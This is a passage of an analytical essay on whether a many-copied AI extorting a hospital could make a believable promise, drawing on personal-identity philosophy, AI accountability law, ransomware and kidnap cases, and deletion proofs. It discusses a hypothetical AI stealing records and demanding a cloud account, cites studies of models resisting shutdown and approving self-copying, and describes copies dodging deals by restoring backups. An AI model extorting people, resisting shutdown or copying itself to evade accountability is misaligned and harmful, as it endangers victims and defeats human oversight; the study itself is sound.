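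Yudkowsky and Soares do think that machines able to read each other's code could make binding deals. In 2014 their institute, MIRI, described FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different languages, so they don't have to match exactly, unlike some of the programs in the previous section. But people can't read an AI well enough to take part in such deals.

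The argument therefore depends on three assumptions: that the AI has no lasting preference for keeping its word, that nobody can punish it later, and that people can't tell whether it is sincere. For the AI threatening the hospital, the first is uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if their developers trained them to talk like honourable people, and deny only that a weak AI's promise would bind the superintelligence it later became. The second is only partly true. Once the hospital has paid, it has nothing left to withhold, but the police could still find the server. The third closely matches the managers' position on Thursday evening.

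*Honorable AI*, an online essay, considers an AI that would keep such a promise. The plan is to find an AI of roughly human ability and offer it half the universe if it first prevents anyone from building dangerous AI for a thousand years. The essay's main reason for optimism is that some people would keep a promise like this even to strange aliens, and that another person could probably identify one of them.

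This AI would have to never lie. It would also have to be able to commit itself, by becoming the kind of system that will do what it has promised, and to know whether it had succeeded. When people offered the deal, it could then say yes only if it had made the commitment. The commitment would have to survive everything the AI learned afterwards, and people would have to be able to tell this AI from one that was lying. *Honorable AI* acknowledges that most people alive today would probably fail the test, that dishonest systems would say yes too, and that nobody knows how to make an honourable one. It guesses that finding out how might take a century.

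Both sides accept that the promise alone is worthless as evidence, but they disagree about whether people could learn to recognise a system that means what it promises. The hospital is in a worse position than the people in the essay, because nobody chose this AI for its honesty and it may well have lied to get the credentials.

An AI can be honourable in this sense without being kind. According to the essay, most honourable systems would probably not treat people especially well unless they had promised to. An AI could in principle rob a hospital and then keep its word exactly. If the hospital's managers somehow knew that it never lied, they would have to believe its threat as well as its promise.

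How much copying matters depends on which estimate of *e* is right. If the AI is as likely as not to break its word, even a single copy has negative leverage on the earlier numbers, because paying carries a 50 per cent risk of harm and refusing carries 10 per cent. Adding copies could not make that promise worth paying for. If *e* is one in a thousand, there is a 95 per cent chance that all fifty copies would keep the promise. Copying reduces credibility most between these extremes, when an AI usually keeps its word because training gave it the habit. A model that kept its promises 98 times out of 100 would look trustworthy in tests of one instance at a time, but if fifty copies decided independently, at least one would probably break the promise.

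## Whether one copy is bound by another copy's promise

Suppose the hospital pays, and the instance that sent the demand promises to leave it alone. A week later, another copy with the same records asks for an account of its own. When the managers object, this copy replies that it never promised them anything.

Whether this copy will keep the promise is a separate question from whether it ought to. The promise's value to the managers depends only on whether the copies will keep it, because that determines the chance of harm after payment. Whether this copy ought to keep it determines whether the AI has broken its word. If the promise covered every copy, the new demand is a breach. If it covered only the instance that made it, the managers are dealing with a second extortionist, and they needed a separate promise from each copy that held the records.

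No copy ought to publish stolen patient records, with or without a promise. It is less clear whether the deal gives each copy a further duty to the hospital. Today's AI systems may not be able to have duties, and philosophers who discuss duplication usually write about people, or about future AI systems that they assume to be conscious. Their arguments still help to work out whose later conduct a promise covers.

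### Three views of who made the promise

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote about fission, in which one person becomes two. Surgeons might transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients might wake up with his memories and character. In *Is What Matters Present in a Fission Scenario*, Muñoz-Corcuera (2024) explains that each patient would be the original person if the other did not exist, but they can't both be him because they are two different people. In *The indeterminacy of identity*, Parfit (1993) argues that psychological continuity (the carrying on of memories, intentions and character) can link a person to several later people, whereas identity can link him to only one. Parfit thought that this continuity is what matters in survival. Muñoz-Corcuera replies that anyone who wants to defend the importance of identity should deny that what matters is still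 there after a split.

The same difficulty affects promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the natural assumption that we can hold someone responsible for a past action only if he is the person who performed it. On that assumption, if neither patient is the original man, neither is bound by anything he promised.

On the pattern view, the promisor is whatever shares the same weights and values. One copy's promise therefore binds every copy, and both of Parfit's patients inherit the original man's promises. If one copy promises the hospital to keep the records private and another promises them to a criminal buyer, then on this view every copy has made both promises and can't keep both. People make conflicting promises too, but they can usually remember the first before they make the second, whereas a copy can't remember a conversation that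 took place on another server. *Love and Fission* discusses a similar conflict that arises when two men who love different women merge into one. Constancy commits the survivor to loving both women, but exclusivity allows him to love only one.

On the instance view, each running process is a separate agent, bound only by its own promises. This view easily handles the conflicting promises, since each copy has made only one. But it makes promises very easy to escape. An AI could promise restraint, then start a new process with the same memory and shut down the old one. Even an accidental crash and restart would cancel every deal it had made.

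A defender of the instance view can answer that a copy may have good reasons to keep a promise it didn't make. In a message from 2002, Dan Fabulich quotes another writer who compares the copy to a son deciding whether to keep his late father's promise. The son considers whether the promise was a good one, and doesn't need to believe that he is his father. Fabulich replies that duplicates are more closely tied than father and son. But a son who declines has not broken his own word, and a copy that declined could make the same excuse.

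The philosopher David Lewis's multiple-occupancy view, which Noonan discusses in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, holds that when one person splits into two, both were there before the split, sharing one body. Both of them therefore made the promise. Applied to an AI, this view would bind every copy that split off after the promise, but the number of parties to the deal would depend on how many copies the AI made later.

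On the group view, a promise binds the copies if they act through a common body that can commit its members, much as a company's contracts still bind it after the manager who signed them leaves. This view can also settle the conflict over the records, because only a promise made in the group's name counts. Its weakness is in explaining what makes a copy a member. If a copy joined by agreeing to the group's rules, its duty rests on its own promise, as on the instance view, and a copy on a hijacked server may never have agreed to anything. If a copy belongs because it has the same weights, the group view becomes the pattern view.

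Smigrodzki (2002) proposes in *The nature of obligation* that duplicates of a person should be jointly and severally responsible for everything the original owed, unless they freely agree to divide it differently. The piece is a message to an online discussion about people who duplicate themselves, and the rule comes from his time as a landlord, when it applied to tenants who shared a lease. It works less well for restraint than for rent, because any one tenant can pay the whole rent but one copy can't refrain on another's behalf. At most, the rule would let the hospital claim compensation from any copy after one of them had published the records.

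### Four copies and one promise

The three views give different answers about which copies the promise binds.

| Copy | Pattern view | Instance view | Group view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made after the promise and remembers it | Bound | Not bound | Bound if it acts through the group |
| Saved on Monday, before Tuesday's promise, and restored on Wednesday | Bound without knowing it | Not bound | Bound if it rejoins the group |
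| Retrained or given new instructions | Depends on how much has changed | Bound only if the same process is still running | Bound while it remains a member |
| Knows of the promise but disputes the other copy's authority | Bound | Not bound | Depends on the group's rules |

The copy that remembers the promise is the hardest case for the instance view. It remembers writing to the hospital and knows what the hospital paid. If the original had shut down a second after the copying, most people would say that the AI had moved to another server and was still bound by its promise. It is hard to see why the copy should be any less bound because the original is still running. This is Parfit's puzzle again, and here it favours the pattern view.

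It is harder to say whether the Monday backup is bound. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines an AI person called Shriya who promises in July to give lectures in China, then dies in August. Technicians restore her from a backup made in March, so she doesn't remember the promise, and she dreads the idea of going. Schwitzgebel suggests that perhaps she should go if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if it dates from her childhood. On this approach, a two-day-old backup would be bound by almost everything its original promised.

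But Schwitzgebel also gives the restored Shriya a good argument against being punished for crimes that the original committed in July. If the March backup had been installed in a second body straight away, she would have lived her own life and not been responsible for what the other Shriya did. The only difference in the actual case is that the backup was installed later. The same argument applies to promises. A reader of the essay objected that if restored copies weren't liable, someone who didn't mind being replaced by her backup could commit crimes and then restore herself. An AI could similarly get out of a deal with a hospital by restoring a backup from before the deal, so there is a practical reason to hold the backup to the promise even if the argument about the second body is sound.

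The third copy has changed since the promise. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, treats the connections between earlier and later selves as matters of degree, and argues that past commitments bind less as these connections weaken. A test of degree suits the pattern view better than a strict test that defines the pattern as the exact weights, because an AI could escape the strict test by changing a single number. But the managers still wouldn't know how much retraining is enough to release a copy. New instructions raise a different problem, because they can reverse a copy's aims without changing any weights. On the instance view, such a copy remains bound if it is still the same process, however much its aims have changed.

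The fourth copy has read the promise and says the other copy had no right to speak for it. On the instance view, the fourth copy is correct. Smigrodzki thinks a person could sign a contract on behalf of a twin he is about to create, because the twin will have all his knowledge and the same motives. That reasoning applies to copies made after the deal, but not to a copy that has run separately for a month and acquired its own knowledge and aims.

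There is a better reply to this copy if it has relied on the original demand. Suppose it writes to the hospital, "You have until Friday," and refers to the first message. It is then using the other copy's threat as its own, so it can't fairly disown the promise that came with that threat, whichever of the three views is right. This reply doesn't work against a copy that makes an entirely new demand.

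### What a restored backup knows

Suppose the AI stole the records on Sunday and sent its demand on Monday afternoon, and the hospital paid on Tuesday in return for the promise. If something restarts the Monday backup on Wednesday, saying that the backup is bound won't make it keep the promise, because it doesn't know about the promise. It may not know about the threat either, depending on what time on Monday the AI saved it.

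| When the AI saved the backup | Has the records? | Knows of the demand? | Knows of the promise? | What it might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | No | No | No | Nothing to this hospital |
| Monday morning | Yes | No | No | Send what it takes to be the first demand |
| Monday night | Yes | Yes | No | Publish on Friday, believing that the hospital refused |
| Tuesday night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep the promise or knowingly break it |

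The Monday night backup makes the threat more credible and the promise less credible, because it has a record of the deadline but not of the deal. The Monday morning backup makes both less credible, because any harm it does will be the same whether the hospital paid or refused.

In the first example, the chance of harm was 90 per cent after refusal and 10 per cent after payment, with $10 million at stake. If a backup from Monday morning also has a 30 per cent chance of restarting and doing the harm, whether or not the hospital paid the first demand, the chance of harm rises to 93 per cent after refusal and 37 per cent after payment. The difference falls from 80 percentage points to 56, and the most the hospital should pay falls from $8 million to $5.6 million. An AI that keeps old backups as insurance therefore loses leverage unless it can tell them what has happened since they were made.

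### Whether copies recognise each other

A copy that knows about another copy's promise may be more likely to keep it if it regards the other copy as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested when models do this. They asked five open-weight models about another system that had the same weights, context, goal and preferences but ran elsewhere. Fewer than 1 per cent of the answers identified that system as the model itself, so these models mostly answered as the instance view would predict.

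Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" in a particular way. The dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments. Models trained to identify with their weights called the identical system "me" in 70 per cent of answers, compared with 80 per cent for those trained to identify with their goal, 83 per cent for their preferences and zero for one running process. Models trained to identify with their whole model family did so in only 39 per cent of answers. When they answered no, it was usually because they treated both systems as parts of one self, which is closer to the group view.

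A developer can therefore use fairly little training to influence which of the three views a model adopts. But none of the tests involved a promise, and the models only chose between written options. A model that calls a copy "me" might still break the copy's promise, just as people break their own.

The training also had side effects that would worry the hospital. In one scenario, a maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to an identical system. The original models approved in 47 per cent of answers, while those that identified with their weights approved in 74 per cent. A copy that identifies with its weights might be more willing to honour another copy's promise, but also more willing to risk deletion by carrying out a threat. The models that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences also approved of making another copy of themselves in 42 to 53 per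 cent of answers, up from 15 per cent before training, although the new copy would have had nothing useful to do.

### Counting AIs by their goals

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) ask how the law could hold copied AI systems to account. They begin with a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and also consults several other companies' models. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of the AIs involved has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody can tell which AI was responsible, or even how many there were.

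Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity connects each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because an AI's owner can't foresee or supervise everything it does, and may be bankrupt or abroad. Penalties would then have to influence the AI directly, by taking away money or computing power that it needs for its goals. This doesn't assume that an AI feels fear or regret.

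Such penalties fail if they fall on the wrong unit. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for everything and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can seize it, so the court has to punish both. Deleting one copy of the hospital's AI could fail for either reason. The remaining copies might be indifferent to its loss, or they might share its goal and be glad that it drew the investigators' attention.

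Copies with the same weights could resemble either pair of twins. Arbel and colleagues describe two instances of one model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. They may cooperate or compete for the same budget. Even copies with identical instructions may have separate interests, because a goal can be indexical, meaning that an agent achieves it only by succeeding itself. If each copy wants *itself* to have a cloud account, the others still have a reason to make their own demands after one succeeds, but if each wants only that some copy has an account, one account could satisfy them all.

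A little evidence suggests that some models care about their copies. In a Palisade experiment that Arbel and colleagues cite, researchers told models that the machine was hosting "the only copy of you" and that after a shutdown they would never run again. Models that already resisted shutdown then resisted more often. But the message made both claims together, so the models may have reacted to the words "never run again" rather than to the lack of another copy.

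### A company that only AIs run

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. A public registry would record the owners. The company could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each of its official actions would need a secure digital certificate, and without one the law would treat the company as not having acted.

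The AI that manages the company could give other AIs limited permissions. One instance might be able to spend up to $100, and another might be able to read the company's settings but not change them. A bank or supplier would check the permission and wouldn't have to know whether it was dealing with the same instance as yesterday. If an AI acted with a valid permission, the company couldn't escape responsibility by claiming that the instance had done more than it should have.

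Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to settle into units with coherent goals, without anyone having to inspect the AIs inside them. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and it may lose both if it gives control of the company to an AI with different aims. It therefore has a reason to share control only with AIs that want the same things. Companies that choose badly will waste their assets and disappear.

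This version of the group view largely solves its membership problem, at least for legal purposes. The company's contracts would remain in force after any particular instance was gone. If its managers restored a backup from Monday, a contract made on Tuesday would still bind the company. If the certificate was valid, a copy could not successfully challenge another copy's authority in law, because the law would not recognise either copy as a legal person separate from the company.

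An AI engaged in extortion would have little reason to register. It would have to name a human owner, whom the police could then find, and an AI that had escaped human control might have no owner to name. A signed ransom demand would be evidence of the crime, and there would be a record of which permission had authorised it. A court could also seize the company's property. In return, the AI could make enforceable contracts, but no court would enforce a contract to pay a ransom.

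Arbel and colleagues think that an AI outside the system would struggle to buy computing power, much like a person without a bank account, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. But the AI in the hospital case is demanding a cloud account paid for by the hospital. If the hospital opened the account in its own name, the cloud company would see a respectable customer and might never learn that an unregistered AI was using it. Stricter checks on AI customers could make such accounts more valuable to extortionists.

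Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because some AIs would present false credentials and some sellers would prefer not to ask questions. They want the law eventually to require registration for AIs that take significant actions in public, and to require the businesses that deal with them to check it. That could hinder the hospital's AI, but it wouldn't make its ransom promise a contract.

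The proposal is still useful for deciding when to treat a set of copies as one party. The copies must share goals and depend on resources that they control together, so that a loss to one is a loss to all. Having the same weights is not enough, and Arbel and colleagues don't require it, since they allow for a single company run by several different models. Fifty copies that draw on one account and want the same outcome come close to being one party. If each copy has its own server and wants an account for itself, the hospital is dealing with fifty parties, however similar their messages look.

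A well-run company of copies still could not fully guarantee its promise of restraint. It can control who signs contracts and spends money because other people will check the certificate, but a copy needs no certificate to post stolen records on a criminal forum. Even if the company promised to pay the hospital if the records ever leaked, a copy that had kept the file and left the company could still publish it.

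## Human extortion groups whose members break the deal

Criminals have already broken deals in this way. In a ransomware attack, intruders encrypt a victim's files, steal copies of them, or both, and demand money for the key or for a promise to delete the copies. In many gangs, a core group writes the software and runs a website for publishing stolen files, while hackers called affiliates break into victims' networks for a share of the ransom. The core group and the affiliate may each hold the data, so the victim depends on both to keep the promise.

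### The affiliate who kept the data

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handles nearly 40 per cent of American medical claims. In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that intruders logged in on 12 February 2024 through a portal that asked only for a password. They moved through the company's network, stole data, and encrypted its systems nine days after the first login. The gang responsible was ALPHV, also known as BlackCat. Witty testified that he made the decision to pay, and CBS News reports that he confirmed the payment was $22 million in bitcoin.

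In early March, a hacker who claimed to have given ALPHV access to the network complained that the gang had kept his share. He said he still had the data, which Change had reportedly paid ALPHV to destroy, according to Krebs on Security's *BlackCat Ransomware Group Implodes After Apparent $22M Payment by Change Healthcare* (2024). ALPHV put a fake police seizure notice on its website, offered its source code for $5 million and shut down. Within weeks a new gang, RansomHub, claimed to hold four terabytes of Change's data and demanded a second payment, according to KFF Health News' *Data Stolen From Change Healthcare Ransomed In Second Attack*. RansomHub later offered the data for sale.

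The payment and the second demand are well documented, but the main source for the quarrel is the affiliate's complaints. It is also unclear what ALPHV had promised. According to *Data allegedly from Change Healthcare ransomware attack raises more questions than answers*, the gang allegedly handed over only a decryption key. If Change paid only for the key, ALPHV did not break a promise to delete the data, but the company still faced a second demand.

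ALPHV had the money and the affiliate had the data, so the affiliate had no reason to honour a deal that had earned him nothing. According to Socket's *Double Whammy Change Healthcare Targeted Again by RansomHub*, RansomHub tried to prevent such quarrels by sending ransoms first to the affiliate, who kept 90 per cent and passed the rest to the core group. This protects affiliates from the core group, but it doesn't protect victims if the core group has kept their files.

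### The gang that kept everything

LockBit was one of the world's most prolific ransomware gangs when Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took over its systems in February 2024. In its standard ransom note, quoted by the journalist Alexander Martin in *LockBit held victims’ data even after receiving ransom payments to delete it*, the gang argued that nobody would pay in future if it failed to delete data after payment. But the agency found data on LockBit's systems from victims who had paid.

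In October the NCA added that LockBit had deleted none of its victims' data from 2023, according to The Record's *Police unmask Aleksandr Ryzhenkov as Evil Corp member and LockBit affiliate*. LockBit's software could delete stolen files, but it also let the core group keep them without telling the affiliate or the victim. An affiliate could have promised deletion in good faith, given the delete command and wrongly believed the files were gone.

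The NCA had an interest in publicising this finding because it wanted to ruin LockBit's reputation. The finding is also about LockBit keeping data, not leaking it. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), many advisers had told victims to pay LockBit because leaks after payment seemed rare. The advisers may have been right about the leaks they could observe. But LockBit still had the files, and anyone who broke into its servers could get them too, so a few months without a leak were poor evidence that the danger had passed.

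LockBit also claimed more control over its members than it exercised. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, the gang apologised, supplied a free decryption key and announced that it had expelled the attacker. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that the attacker stayed, built 127 more attacks and negotiated with 50 victims. If an AI told the managers that it had deleted a disobedient copy, they would find it just as hard to check.

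### Second demands from unknown senders

PowerSchool sells software that stores student records. In 2024 Matthew Lane, a student in Massachusetts, used stolen credentials to copy those records to a server he had leased in Ukraine. The company then received a threat to leak data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers unless it paid about $2.85 million. Its chief executive, Hardeep Gulati (2025), told customers that PowerSchool had paid after discovering the breach in December and had received assurances and evidence that the data had been deleted.

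On 4 May 2025, school boards in Toronto and neighbouring Peel were among those that received new demands over the same data, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025). North Carolina's education authorities received a note demanding 25 bitcoin within 72 hours. It bore the name of the well-known hacking group ShinyHunters, but the pseudonymous blogger Dissent could not verify who wrote it (*PowerSchool paid a hacker's extortion demand*, 2025). State officials said PowerSchool believed the original attacker was responsible, but the officials couldn't confirm this.

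Lane had earlier helped extort a telecommunications company, which asked whether paying would end the threat. *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) quotes his reply: "We are the only ones with a copy of this data now." Neither the company nor PowerSchool had any way to test such a claim. The new demands could have come from Lane, a partner, or a stranger who had obtained the files. They also went to school authorities that had not negotiated the first deal, just as the next message in the hospital's case might go to the patients.

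Even a gang whose members all keep their word can lose control of the data it stole. In June 2026 a group named Icarus stole customer records held by Klue, a market intelligence company. Klue reportedly paid, and Icarus told the company it was taking steps to delete the records. Reports then emerged that somebody had hacked Icarus, and another group posted what appeared to be the same data with a new demand. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) concludes that proof of deletion covers only one copy, and anyone involved could have another on a flash drive.

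These cases became known because the deals failed. A victim who pays and never hears from the gang again has no reason to publicise it, so the cases show how gangs break their promises but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### How many victims still pay

| Who counted | Cases counted | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware by Veeam | Its own cases, April to June 2026 | 19% |
| Coveware by Veeam | Those of its cases in which attackers stole data without encrypting anything | 15% |
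| Chainalysis | Ransomware victims in 2025 (an estimate) | 28% |
| Ransomnews | Victims whose decision became public, January to August 2026 | Just under 9% |

The 19 per cent is the lowest rate Coveware has recorded, down from 36 per cent two years earlier. Coveware's latest figure is "fewer than one in four", according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026), which also gives the Chainalysis estimate. The Ransomnews count comes from DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026). It probably understates the share of all victims who pay, since those who do have good reason to keep quiet.

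Coveware helps companies respond to extortion. Its owner, Veeam, sells backup software and so benefits if customers believe that paying is futile. Coveware acknowledges that its figures describe its own cases, not a representative sample. Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency payments.

Figures on repeat extortion are much weaker. In a 2024 survey by Cybereason, which sells security software, 78 per cent of organisations that had paid a ransom reported another attack. But many of those attacks came from different criminals, and a new break-in doesn't mean that anyone broke a promise about the old data. In ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026), James Finlay of Coveware described an extreme case in which a victim had to pay eight times.

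Coveware has given several explanations for the fall in payments. Its July report emphasises victims' growing doubts about what happens after they pay, while Finlay credits backups and security spending. In 2025 the company also credited law enforcement and legal advisers, according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*. DCOD also cites laws that ban public bodies from paying, such as North Carolina's.

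The cases without encryption help separate these explanations. A backup restores encrypted files but can't stop a thief from publishing stolen ones, so backups can't account for the low rate of 15 per cent. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 per cent of victims paid in a similar campaign by the gang CL0P in 2021. Many victims then saw payment as a practical way to end the problem.

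Distrust probably explains part of the decline, but some companies have lost the same customer data more than once in a year, so another leak harms them less. Victims may also pay more often after encryption because their business has stopped, not only because they can test a key as soon as they receive it. No published figures separate these causes.

Some victims still pay large sums for silence. In the same quarter that payment rates fell to a record low, the average payment rose 176 per cent to $1.9 million, largely because a gang called Silent Ransom was extorting prominent law firms. These firms had a great deal to lose, which fits the earlier rule for when to pay.

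### Why most kidnappers release their hostages

Kidnappers also have trouble making their promises believable, yet they usually release their hostages after payment. The economist Anja Shortland explains why in *Kidnap* (2019). Kidnappers need somewhere to hold a hostage for weeks or months, and they often need the consent of whoever controls the area, such as a clan, a rebel group or a mafia. These local rulers also profit from businesses that would leave if hostages never came home, so they have a reason to discipline a gang that cheats.

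A small group of insurers at Lloyd's of London dominates the market for kidnap insurance. They rely on professional negotiators, who learn how different gangs behave and bargain slowly to keep ransoms low. A gang that keeps a hostage after payment may find the next negotiation much harder. Insurers and gangs both expect to do business again, and each side has someone who can punish a breach.

A promise to free a hostage is also easier to keep, because there is only one of him, his family can see that he is home, and the kidnappers would have to capture him again to repeat their demand. None of this is true of stolen records, because a gang can return the files and still keep copies.

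Other people's interests can undo a ransom deal. In April 2011, Somali pirates accepted a ransom for the tanker *Asphalt Venture* and released the ship. But they kept seven of its Indian crew because the Indian navy had captured other pirates, whom the shipowner had no power to free.

Peace agreements can fail for a similar reason when a faction that rejects the deal goes on fighting. Political scientists call such factions spoilers. In *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter argue that spoilers' attacks do the most damage when the other side thinks the leaders who signed could have prevented them, because the attacks then look like evidence of bad faith. If the leaders seem too weak to stop the attacks, the other side has less reason to doubt their intentions.

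In August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, a splinter group called the Real IRA killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh. The leaders of Sinn Féin, the party linked to the main IRA, condemned the attack, and the agreement survived. An AI that had claimed complete control over its copies would find it harder to disown one that broke a deal. The hospital also has less reason to forgive a broken deal than the parties to a peace agreement, because they can still prevent the next bombing, while the hospital has nothing left to protect once a copy has published all the records.

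### How far copies resemble gang members

A dispute over money caused the clearest break in these cases. ALPHV's affiliate kept his money separate from the group's, and he received none of the ransom. Copies that share one account and want the same outcome would not have this grievance, which lowers the estimated probability of a broken promise. This advantage disappears if each copy wants its own account.

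Gang members also quarrel and leave. The founder of The Gentlemen, one of the two most active gangs in the third quarter of 2026, appears to have worked with its rival Qilin until a dispute over an unpaid cut. He then drew former colleagues away by offering them 90 per cent of each ransom, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026). Copies with a shared goal are less likely to leave for better pay, which also lowers the estimate.

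But a rival has to persuade an affiliate, whereas anyone who takes over a copy's server can give the copy new instructions, and could order it to demand another ransom even if its weights still inclined it to keep promises. A copy can also come to behave differently from the others as its memory grows, or start from a backup made before the deal. These possibilities raise the estimate, especially for copies on hijacked servers, because a server that one intruder could enter may be open to another.

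Members of a human gang differ, so a victim can expect some to be less reliable than others. There is evidence that copies of an AI often choose alike, so training could change the estimated risk of a broken deal for all of them at once. The estimate would be lower if training made the AI keep its promises, and higher if training made it break them when that benefits it.

Fear of punishment may stop some people from selling a victim's data after payment. Lane went to prison, and three governments imposed sanctions on LockBit's leader. A copy of an AI can lose its server, but that may not deter it if other copies will continue its work. This makes the estimated chance that a copy breaks the deal slightly higher than for a member of a human gang. The difference is small because many ransomware criminals live where foreign police can't reach them.

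An AI making its first threat has no reputation to protect. Many human gangs have little reputation either, since 51 of the 117 ransomware brands active in the third quarter of 2026 had listed no victims in the previous quarter. LockBit had a valuable name and still kept its victims' data, so an AI's lack of reputation should raise the estimated chance that it breaks a deal only a little.

The largest difference may be the number of parties holding the victim's files. LockBit had 194 affiliates, but they did not all hold every victim's files. In the cases above, the danger could have come from just two or three people or groups. If three parties hold the files and each independently has a 7 per cent chance of breaking the deal, the chance that at least one does so is 20 per cent. Now suppose that each copy of an AI has only a half per cent chance, one-fourteenth as high. With ten independent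 copies the risk would be 5 per cent, but with fifty it would be 22 per cent, slightly higher than with the three human parties.

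## What could make the promise of a many-copied AI believable

Before paying, the managers could ask the AI to back its promise with something they can check. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which asks how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI gave it overwhelming power, describes two ways to make such a promise credible. A state can make sacrifices that show its intentions or change its incentives. It can also make breaking its word difficult or impossible.

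Without such backing, the AI's promise may not even reach the copies it is meant to cover. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies AI agents that promise future actions that nothing in their set-up will carry out. It calls a promise "anchored" only if the agent immediately does something to make it happen, such as saving a note for a later session. By that standard, the promise "no copy of me will publish your records" is unanchored until the instance that made it has told the other copies about the deal, and the managers can't see whether it has.

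### A reputation that every copy shares

Some criminals keep their word for the sake of future business. Joe Hoosech, who handles ransomware incidents for the insurer Cowbell, estimates in IT Brew's *What happens after a company pays a ransom?* that 75 to 80 per cent of organisations that pay get their data decrypted without a leak. But the security company Proofpoint looked at 953 companies and found that more than a third of those that paid received new demands, according to Origo's *Ha fizetünk a hackereknek, jó eséllyel tovább fognak zsarolni* (2026). Both figures could be right, since a gang can demand more money without leaking anything.

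*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that reputation works only if others can monitor behaviour accurately and the players are patient. For a copied AI, this means that future victims must blame all the copies for what one of them does, and that the copies must expect to make more demands.

Even then, a copy may not care enough about the others. Imagine that a second demand would bring one copy $400,000 but cost the fifty copies $5 million in total, because later victims would refuse to pay. A copy that cares about the whole group would hold back, but one that counts only its own $100,000 share of the loss would send the demand.

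Future victims could partly solve their side of the problem by treating any leak after a payment as a breach by the AI, whichever copy was responsible. Schelling points out that when nobody can observe whether a person has kept a bargain, the parties may have to tie it to something they can observe. An employer who can't tell which employee is stealing, for example, might punish all of them. Holding all the copies responsible would give them a reason to restrain each other. But they would also be blamed if an unrelated thief leaked the records, and the more often that happened, the less they would gain by keeping their word.

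A reputation can also pass to someone who did nothing to earn it. KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (2026) reports that police arrested the original members of ShinyHunters one by one, and that control of the name eventually passed to another hacker. The hospital could look up how an AI using a known name had treated earlier victims, but it could not check whether the same system was still behind the name or expected to be running next month.

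### Returning passwords and deleting files

In spring 2026 ShinyHunters stole 3.65 terabytes of data from Instructure, the company behind the online learning platform Canvas, affecting nearly 9,000 organisations. Instructure made a deal but has not confirmed whether it paid, according to Information Age's *Canvas breach*. The hackers returned the data, promised not to extort any of Instructure's customers, and supplied "shred logs", files that supposedly record the destruction of the remaining copies. OPB's *Deal reached with hackers to delete data* (2026) reports that Instructure acknowledged it had no way to be sure those copies had been destroyed.

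PowerSchool told its clients that it had observed the deletion of their data, as Dissent reports, but new demands arrived anyway. A better log of the deletion would not have helped. Broadbent and Islam (2019) explain in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* that nobody can prove a deletion using ordinary information alone, because ordinary information can be copied. *Proving Erasure* (2019) adds that copying is undetectable, so a server can't show that it kept no secret backup.

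There are two exceptions, but neither helps the hospital. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) mentions a limited proof in which the checker makes a machine with a known amount of memory fill all of it with new data, leaving no room for the old. This fails if the machine has already sent the old data somewhere else. The other exception uses quantum states, which in general nobody can copy. Broadbent and Islam show that the recipient of a message encoded in quantum states can prove that he has given up any chance of reading it. But the sender has to encode the message before handing it over, and the hospital kept its records as ordinary files.

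Copies of the AI are also ordinary files, so even if the managers watched it wipe forty-nine servers, they would not know whether a fiftieth still held a copy.

Passwords are different, because the hospital can change them, which makes every copy of the old ones worthless. Schelling gives a similar example of two countries that want to keep an island out of military use. If neither can trust the other's promise, they may have to destroy the island's usefulness.

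Instructure also revoked credentials and access tokens and changed its internal keys, according to The Hacker News' *Instructure Reaches Ransom Agreement with ShinyHunters to Stop 3.65TB Canvas Leak* (2026). None of these steps depended on the hackers' honesty. But Instructure had already revoked the hackers' access on 29 April, when it first noticed them, and they returned on 7 May by exploiting the same weakness in its support tickets. The hospital therefore has to close the AI's way in as well as change the passwords. The AI could make a useful concession by revealing how it got in and which credentials it holds. The managers could test everything it disclosed, but they couldn't confirm that it had left nothing out.

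New passwords also reduce what the hospital should pay for a promise. Suppose $6 million of the $10 million damage would come from disrupted systems and $4 million from published records. In the earlier example with ten copies, the promise was worth up to $4.7 million. Once new passwords keep the AI from disrupting the systems, the promise is worth at most $1.9 million.

### Paying a little at a time

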